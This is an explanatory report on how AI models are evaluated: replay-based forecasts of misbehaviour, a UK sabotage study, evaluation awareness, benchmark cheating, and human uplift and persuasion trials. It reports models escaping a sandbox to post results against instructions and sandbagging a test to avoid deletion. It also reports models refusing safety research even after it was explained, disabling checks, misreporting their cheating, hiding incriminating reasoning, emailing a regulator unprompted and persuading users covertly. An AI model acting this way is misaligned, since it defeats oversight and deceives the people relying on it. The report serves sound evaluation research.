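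In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the judge flagged 34 seriously unwanted actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is less certain to hold in real use. The simulated sessions were a little easier to tell from real ones than in the earlier test (42.6%), and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. OpenAI treats the result as evidence more about use inside the company than about use by customers.

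Old sessions are probably a poor guide to agents that can work for much longer than their predecessors, because records of models that give up after a few minutes contain few of the situations that a more persistent model gets into. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated test computer so that it could post its results on a public website, despite an instruction to post them only on the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed such behaviour, and the company discovered it only through limited internal use, which it then paused. OpenAI does not say whether those tests included a simulation.

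### The test an outsider could run

Governments and independent researchers cannot normally see private ChatGPT conversations. A public alternative is WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested how well WildChat works as a substitute. The researchers took about 100,000 of the conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in real use.

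The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average. For dishonest and otherwise misaligned behaviours, the average error was 3.6 when the judge could read the model's private reasoning and 4.0 when it could not, as is usual for outsiders. Access to the reasoning helped most in detecting when a model was hiding its uncertainty. In the main study, which used three of the five models, forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

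A threefold error is large compared with the changes a tester wants to detect. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000 replies, the real rate could easily be 3 or 30. In the main study, only four of the 27 changes in harmful content between successive models were larger than threefold. WildChat can therefore show roughly which problems are common and which are rare, but an official should not use it to decide whether a model meets a fixed limit.

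WildChat is somewhat better for comparing models, because every model answers the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each behaviour, by WildChat and by real use, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. In the main study, WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Both results are clearly better than chance, but a buyer using such a comparison for a single behaviour would choose the worse model about one time in three. WildChat also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although its conversations took place long before that behaviour existed.

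The forecasts were worst for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agent work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few extreme ratios may account for most of the larger one. It is still believable that the forecasts were worse for these six, because two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and a model has little opportunity to misuse tools in a short chat.

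#### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare fifteen models from four developers. The models answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without a list of what to look for. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit. Petri generates long conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or resisting human control.

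Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is remarkable for two such different tests. One consists largely of short, ordinary and rather dated chats from WildChat, where about 3% of the prompts are only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not know which is right. A model's everyday behaviour may reflect a general tendency that also appears when the stakes are high, in which case an inexpensive test on ordinary chats would provide some evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as made-up facts, poor judgment about what to refuse, or too much willingness to comply. The two tests would then agree because both measure ordinary quality, and neither ranking would be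 much evidence about serious misbehaviour.

The second explanation seems safer to assume until somebody compares the rankings on Petri's most serious behaviours alone. A time trend could also produce much of the agreement, because both methods gave newer models better scores, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank old and new models similarly. Some points in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models from their release dates.

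The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, whose training follows the same policies as the judge's. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share the bias. The comparison involves no real traffic, so it shows only that two tests agree. For the other companies' models, nobody has checked either test against real use.

### What the evidence covers

All the forecasts checked so far involve OpenAI's models, users and judge. The follow-up results also come from OpenAI, and no other developer seems to have published a similar check. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to test how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models. Such tests would be especially useful because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models and may suit OpenAI better than its competitors.

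The same judge is used before and after release. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both settings, the forecast can match the later count perfectly even though both are half the true rate. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the judge's count carries over, but humans need to check the judge's own accuracy separately. For several kinds of dishonesty, the judge relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If this continues, the judge could miss more and more misbehaviour without the forecasts appearing less accurate.

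The researchers also left out much of ChatGPT's traffic. The main study excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The excluded users may well ask about more sensitive matters. The researchers also left out all use of the models in other companies' products, so for a hospital or bank that builds its own application on the model, the forecasts do not replace a test under its own conditions.

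The method cannot measure rare harms, including the deliberate ones that governments worry about most. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. This could help, but not with attacks that people invent only after they discover what the new model can do.

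### What a government would need

A government that wanted to run the method itself would need recent conversations, early access to the model with the same instructions and tools as the product, and preferably the model's private reasoning. It would also need a second sample of conversations after release to check the forecast, because an unchecked forecast is no better than any other test score. The British and American institutes already get early access to models, but nothing in their published agreements suggests that they get users' conversations, and privacy law would make sharing them difficult.

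Detecting a change in a rare behaviour also requires many conversations. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies with the old model and 15 with the new one. A tester would need about 780,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. WildChat has enough conversations for this, but a test using 100,000, as Sheahan and Carroll did, would often miss the increase. If both rates were ten times as high, about 78,000 replies from each model would be enough.

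It would probably be easiest for the developer to run the simulation on its own computers and give the government only the forecasts, the judge's instructions and the sample sizes. Officials or an outside auditor would keep these until the developer repeats the count on real traffic, and would check a sample of the judge's decisions under supervision. No private conversation would have to leave the company. A government that offers its own chatbots could also use citizens' conversations with them, after removing personal details, to forecast how a new model would behave there.

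The developer would also have to keep its measuring method unchanged until the second count. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation too much, by its own account, to compare the forecasts fairly with the real rates. It says it will prioritize such checks in future. OpenAI could have made the comparison by keeping a copy of the old software and running it once more a few weeks after release, and a government could make that a condition of accepting the forecasts as evidence.

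## Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

Models can hardly tell replayed conversations from real use, which is another advantage of replay over most tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, the model labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It gave that label to almost 100% of transcripts from conventional tests such as SWE-Bench. A model that recognises tests so easily could behave better in them than elsewhere.

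Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It mainly threatens propensity results, because a propensity test is only useful if the model behaves as it would without a tester. Passing a capability test still demonstrates the capability if the model knew about the test, but a failure may be deliberate. In *Evaluation Awareness*, Joe O'Brien describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a chemistry test contained a hidden note threatening high-scoring models with deletion. OpenAI's o3 worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

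Capability scores suffer more from cheating, in which a model solves a task by a route that defeats the purpose of the test.

### The British sabotage study

The UK AISI has examined both models' awareness of being tested and their behaviour in the same set of tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. It studied three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5) and, for part of the work, OpenAI's GPT-5.

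In each scenario, the tested model is a coding agent inside the company with a research task, such as writing training data that makes a model less likely to protect itself from shutdown, or choosing a monitor to flag suspicious traffic. Every task gives the model chances to do poor work without admitting it. The researchers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether a user was present, and whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one.

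The whole environment was simulated using Petri, Anthropic's audit software, with a second model playing the user and writing the output of every tool. Petri alone often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output, so the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, sends to its model, and copied the program's instructions and tools.

#### How models recognised the tests

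To check how realistic this environment was, the researchers collected records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the simulation. They then showed each Claude model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The Opus 4.5 preview was right 62% of the time, and the other two models did no better than guessing.

All three models could, however, reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes awareness that comes from the environment, which the researchers had mostly removed, from awareness that comes from the task, which remained. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly reports that the awareness of openly available models depended more on whether the task was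 plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

Souly and colleagues argue that awareness of the second kind may be less of a problem than it seems. If a real company gave a model the same sensitive task, the model might suspect a test there too and behave the same way. This argument is reasonable for short tasks but weaker for an agent that works in a company for weeks, because the agent could see its changes take effect and find years of old files that no tester would invent. Its suspicion might then fade, which a short simulation cannot reproduce.

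#### What the absence of sabotage supports

The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An LLM judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers concluded that these were false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for suboptimal work.

This is good evidence that the models do not routinely sabotage research tasks like these. It is much weaker evidence about a model that behaves badly only when it feels sure that nobody is testing it. Suppose a model would sabotage one task in ten if it believed the task was real, and never if it recognised a test. The number of runs that testers need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case then depends on how often it recognises them:

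| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 80% | 149 |
| 99% | about 3,000 |
| All | no number is enough |

The researchers never found a confirmed case of sabotage, so they had no examples to tune the judge on, and they do not know how much subtle sabotage it would miss. They could estimate this by instructing a model to sabotage some of the tasks and counting how many of these the judge catches.

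Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less often. The models that refused objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, said they should not take part in their own training, or considered the changes too far-reaching to make without human approval. The purpose of the research mattered most. Telling a model that the research would change a different model made no overall difference to refusals.

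Refusals also limit the sabotage result, because a model that openly declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. There is a little evidence that the refusals carry over to real use. While the researchers were preparing the study, Sonnet 4.5 refused to reformat some text describing their scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake tests for real use, until a researcher added a page explaining why the work was important. The Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the explanation. Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the behaviour was not confined to the test.

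### How testers measure awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search its answers and reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the British scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning, so this result is not comparable with the others.

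Such counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition can even rise while mentions fall. O'Brien cites UK AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An official who saw only the disclosure rates would conclude that the problem was disappearing. Mentions don't follow a steady trend either, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes them significantly more often than earlier models.

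Training can also change how often a model remarks that it is being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared successive versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Such remarks became much more common after the last stage of training, in which the model is rewarded for answers that software can check. Testing a version from before that stage would have understated the final model's rate.

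#### Asking the model

A tester can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several differently worded questions about each transcript, then scored the transcript by the share of that model's answers that labelled it a test.

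The researchers report results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. Question wordings that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose a separate set of questions for each model.

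Li and colleagues' most useful finding is that the scores of real conversations, which testers use for comparison, depend on which model wrote them. In one experiment, six models judged real conversations written by each of the six. All of the conversations came from real use, so the writer should have made no difference, but it explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge considered the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, scoring them about 0.16 lower on the 0-to-1 scale than those of the other writers. The researchers traced most of the effect to the models' writing styles and a smaller part to the users' tasks.

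A tester who compares test transcripts with real conversations written mostly by Claude will therefore get a clearer separation and a higher awareness score than one who uses conversations written by GPT or Gemini. This can change how the models rank. It may also have influenced the British realism check, where all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5 but each model judged its own simulated sessions.

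Rewriting the end of a conversation does not solve this problem. When Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of each conversation with new ones from the judging model, the original writer still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. OpenAI's simulations also combine an old model's messages with a new model's reply, but both models come from the same family, which probably keeps the effect small. Li and colleagues recommend taking real conversations from the same family as the judge, and offer a statistical correction for testers who cannot get such conversations.

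Asking a model whether it recognises a test has problems that choosing different transcripts cannot fix. The question itself may suggest a test to the model, and the model may not answer honestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also points out that a correct answer afterwards does not prove that the model recognised the test while it was working.

#### Looking inside the model

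When a model is openly available, researchers can look in its internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They compared each model's activity when it read "You are talking to a real user" and when it read "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used the difference to sort ordinary chats from benchmark questions. This sorting worked moderately well in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each.

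This internal signal barely predicted whether the models wrote that they might be in a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of such awareness. Across individual questions, the rank correlation between the signal and these remarks never exceeded 0.19, about what the researchers got when they replaced the signal with random directions. This may be because the signal partly reflects the format of benchmark questions, which can differ from ordinary chats whether or not the model recognises a test.

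*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models and found that most did not correlate with each other. Testers who report a single awareness score for a model should therefore explain how they obtained it.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

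Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, came close to this by telling models about the test. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, adding one of several notes to each. The table shows how much each note changed the share of requests the models refused, compared with no note.

| Note to the model | Harmful requests (pp) | Harmless requests (pp) |
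|---|---|---|
| We log answers to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| We log answers, and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a formal safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The test note increased refusals of harmful requests in every model and every language. Refusals rose by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the two level. A tester whose questions were obviously part of a test would therefore miss that speakers of Hindi or Tamil got slightly less protection than English speakers in ordinary use.

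Part of the effect may not come from the model believing it is being tested. A note about a safety test also reminds the model that safety matters, and in the experiments on agents with tools, plain safety reminders changed behaviour considerably without mentioning a test. Being told about a test is also different from noticing one, and the models were fairly small and had their reasoning switched off. The 13.8-point figure is therefore at best a rough guide to how much test awareness inflates a frontier model's scores. Garg and colleagues also cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that remarks about being tested had only a limited effect on behaviour.

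#### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also weaken the signs of test awareness inside a model and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. One would expect this if the model had behaved well partly because it noticed the tests.

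Feng and colleagues found a reason to be careful with such results. They identified the 5,000 neurons (single units inside a model) whose activity changed most when an open reasoning model wrote about being tested, and held that activity at its normal level. The share of answers that mentioned being tested fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But in QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals fell even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of those mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals.

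Part of the drop in refusals had a more direct cause, because many of the neurons also push the model towards refusing whether or not it recognises a test. When the researchers preserved that part of the neurons' output and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals came back, while remarks about tests stayed rare. An experiment that seems to suppress a model's awareness of tests may therefore also suppress some of its caution. The Sonnet 4.5 result has the same weakness, since nobody has separated the two effects there.

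Removing a model's remarks about being tested also does not guarantee that it will behave as it would in real use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add one kind of label to computer code more often in tests than in use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7 percentage points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller one. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave differently in tests, the result shows only that a model can do this, not that commercial models do.

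Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### More realistic tests

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, testers can try to remove those details. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a team that included staff of the UK AISI and Anthropic, developed two ways of doing this for Petri audits. The first, critique refinement, spends extra computing on each message or tool output that the auditing model sends:

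1. The auditing model drafts four versions.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft for looking like part of a test, and the auditing model revises it. The copy then chooses the more realistic of the old and new versions. This happens twice for each draft.
3. The four resulting versions compete in pairs, again with the copy as judge, and the winner goes into the audit.

The researchers then asked the tested model to compare whole audits with real conversations. The "win rate" is the share of comparisons in which the model rated the audit more realistic, so 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

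| Tested model | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, refined audit | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside the coding program its customers use, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the traffic. In coding audits, it raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the best result for every model.

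Even so, the newest models recognised most audits, even when the researchers used opening requests from real coding sessions, so an unusual task cannot be the only explanation. Models recognise OpenAI's replays much less often because most of each conversation is genuine, but the replays mostly contain ordinary situations. A tester who wants to know what a model would do with a chance to sabotage its successor has to invent that situation. Models also sometimes recognise replays of agent work. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in about a tenth of its simulated coding sessions.

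The refined audits also differed from the standard ones in content, so the last column of the table does not establish that three of the models had been hiding bad behaviour. The refined audits were longer, and their requests for harm were less blatant and built up more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful steps buried in routine work, but it had refused in the standard audits, where the harm was stated openly. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it saw proof of wrongdoing and could not reach a person. The refined audits never put it in that position. These differences could have changed the models' behaviour even if awareness had no effect. To separate the two, testers would need to use the same tasks in both settings, as the Evaluation Differential requires.

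More realistic tests can also reduce misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, an audit system for Google's Gemini agents. Its developers found that sabotage fell to almost zero with realistic environments and fewer nudges.

With critique refinement, the audits drifted from the situations they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5, and each cost about as much as a standard audit extended from 30 turns to 235. Longer standard audits at the same cost uncovered more bad behaviour but were less realistic. A tester looking for faults would probably prefer the longer audits, while one who wants to rely on a clean result would prefer the more realistic ones. Critique refinement also lets a copy of the tested model help design its own test, though the researchers saw no sign that it abused this.

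### Cheating on capability tests

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define evaluation cheating as any solution that exploits a gap between the task the tester intended and the task actually set, and so makes the result invalid. A solution can count as cheating even if the model broke no explicit rule and did not know the solution was improper. Hamin and Edelman distinguish "solution contamination", where a model finds the answer somewhere, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

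They searched the centre's old test records with an AI tool and found both kinds:

| Benchmark | What models did | Runs solved this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

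Cheating is most misleading on difficult tests, such as those governments use to look for new dangerous capabilities. An extra 0.3 points hardly matters if a model solves 70% of tasks without cheating, but an extra 4.8 points inflates the score by almost half if it solves only 10%. The effect can be much larger than in CAISI's records. NIST cites a finding by Scale AI that models scored about 15% lower on some benchmarks after losing access to a website that hosted many of the answers.

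#### The British findings

In July 2026, the UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its hacking tests. It counts attempts as well as successes, and defines cheating as a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. An LLM monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being told to, for example by searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that were not the target, or probing the test software for the answer.

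More capable models did not cheat noticeably more or less than others, and AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how the developer trained the model, not just on its raw ability. NIST describes research by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that seems to contradict this, since more capable models generally cheated more. That study used tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. A more capable model may be better at finding ways to cheat on such tasks, but it has less need to cheat on solvable ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found a weak tendency for models to exploit loopholes more often when they reasoned more, with large differences between models.

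Asking the models was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they did not consistently admit it. They described their own attempts as wrong less than half of the time. Sometimes they acknowledged an action but insisted that the rules allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood them. Reading their written reasoning was not much more reliable. It often did not mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

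AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. They believe that undetected cheating has not inflated those results, but they cannot rule it out. Reading transcripts takes time, which is scarce before a release. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

#### How to score a run with cheating

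A tester that finds cheating still has to decide how to score the affected runs. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, solves 50 without cheating, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the cheated runs count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. If the tester leaves them out, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

None of these is clearly the model's true capability, because nobody knows how many of the 20 tasks it would have solved honestly. The true figure must lie between 50% and 70%, and a careful report would give both bounds. It would be better still to close the loophole and repeat those runs. That would also make comparisons between models fairer, because a model that follows the rules is otherwise at a disadvantage to one that doesn't.

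### Whether cheating rates carry over

Cheating is also a propensity, and a user may want to know how often a model will cut corners in real work. The American and British figures are a poor guide to that. They aren't even comparable with each other, because CAISI counted only successful cheating, in old records collected for other purposes, while AISI counted attempts in hacking tests. The rate also depends heavily on the opportunities a test offers. Even within CAISI's records, the share of runs solved by cheating was 16 times as high on one hacking benchmark as on another. A model with no internet access cannot look up the answers, and a model that can easily solve a task has little reason to cheat.

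Models' ranking by cheating rate might be more stable across tests than the rates themselves, but there is no good evidence yet. Hamin and Edelman report rates by benchmark, not by model, so their figures provide no ranking to compare with AISI's. A low rate on one test could mean that a model rarely cheats, or that its training happened to cover the kinds of loophole in that test.

Predicting behaviour in real use from test results is harder still. Some cheating, such as searching for a benchmark's published answers, has no equivalent in a customer's work. But an agent can also disable a failing check in a programmer's own project, and the programmer may not notice for months. Testers could help operators by reporting these two kinds of cheating separately. In the most serious cases, models have acted outside their test environment. After several disclosures of such incidents in 2026, Anthropic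 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

CAISI and AISI could find out at little expense whether the order carries over between testers. Each could run the same five models on its own tasks, using a shared definition of cheating, and both could mark the same sample of transcripts. If they put the models in the same order, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since two unrelated rankings of five models have a 1 in 120 chance of matching.

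## Trials with people who use the models

A model that solves a test task without cheating may still be of little help to a person doing the same task. A patient may leave out an important symptom, or a novice may follow good instructions badly. Researchers therefore have to measure what people achieve when they use the model.

### Randomised trials and uplift

In the simplest kind of trial, researchers give all the volunteers the same task but let only a randomly chosen half use the model. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so the model is the cause of any difference in results larger than chance would produce. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would be much less reliable, because the users may already have been better at the task.

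Uplift is the difference between the groups:

uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

If 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 2. The figure depends on what the group without the model is allowed to use. People with internet access usually do better than people without it, which leaves less room for uplift.

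*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers usually use "uplift" to mean help that could create or increase a risk, while others use it to mean any improvement in performance. It recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison.

### Software work

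The latest trial, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two Anthropic models. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of working time to make a program that gives a language model extra training run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result covers a single task and counts only the hours when the person was working. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helped compared with no AI.

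METR had found it increasingly hard to run trials with such a comparison. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why a trial that began in August 2025 gave unreliable data. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the measured speed-up is too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once.

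In an earlier trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of 246 tasks that 16 developers did in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Asking users how much a model helps them is therefore a poor substitute for a trial.

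Coding benchmarks would not have predicted a slowdown, because they usually measure whether a model can finish a well-defined change that software can check. The developers in the trial had to fit the model's code into large projects with demanding standards, and they already knew those projects well, so they had less to gain from help. The trial had only sixteen developers, and its result may not hold for beginners or unfamiliar code.

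The results of another small trial agreed better with the earlier benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) followed up CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. Once models had nearly solved the benchmark, five people tried to reproduce 20 papers with and without an agent. They finished faster with the agent and also recovered better when they got stuck. But all five were co-authors, and the study could not check whether their results were correct.

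*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output did. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code and asked for changes more often. The study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that even an accurate measure of one person's speed can overstate the gain to the whole company.

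Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research are also becoming harder to measure. As benchmarks run out of difficult tasks, trials may become more useful for telling strong models apart.

### Persuasion

A chatbot can be very persuasive in a test but have little influence on its users if they rarely discuss politics with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined both situations in one experiment. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody.

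For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on the payment whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| | Covert argument | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Everyday use over eight weeks | One chat within a survey |
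| Share of people who encountered the topic | 60% | Everyone who had the chat |
| Median words in sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| When researchers measured opinions | At the end of the eight weeks | Immediately after the chat |
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval -1.6 to 3.7), but there was a small effect on the more sensitive three-question scale.

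The two conditions differ in much more than setting, so the experiment does not show that the same argument is ten times weaker in everyday use. According to the published figures, the covert instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who encountered the argument, so low exposure explains a factor of about 2 in the tenfold gap.

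Delay may explain another factor of 2. Among people whose conversations offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14. The shorter and milder arguments, along with any other differences, would account for the remaining factor of about 2.6. This breakdown is rough, because people who discuss money or work just before a survey may differ from the rest.

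Before the experiment, Velez and colleagues also replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions did not change more. A replay like the ones OpenAI uses can therefore help forecast what a chatbot will write without predicting how the text will affect the reader.

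Covert persuasion might have even less effect in real use. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and later added economic news and suggested topics because only a third of the treated group had encountered the argument after five weeks. But they kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company that trained its model to persuade could have more influence, though users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

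#### Real donations

Researchers from Oxford and the UK AISI tested how persuasive models are in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the last, 2,888 people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with a chatbot about a neutral topic, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

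The models also outperformed people in the tests on political opinions, changing opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. But this lead depended on how much the models wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

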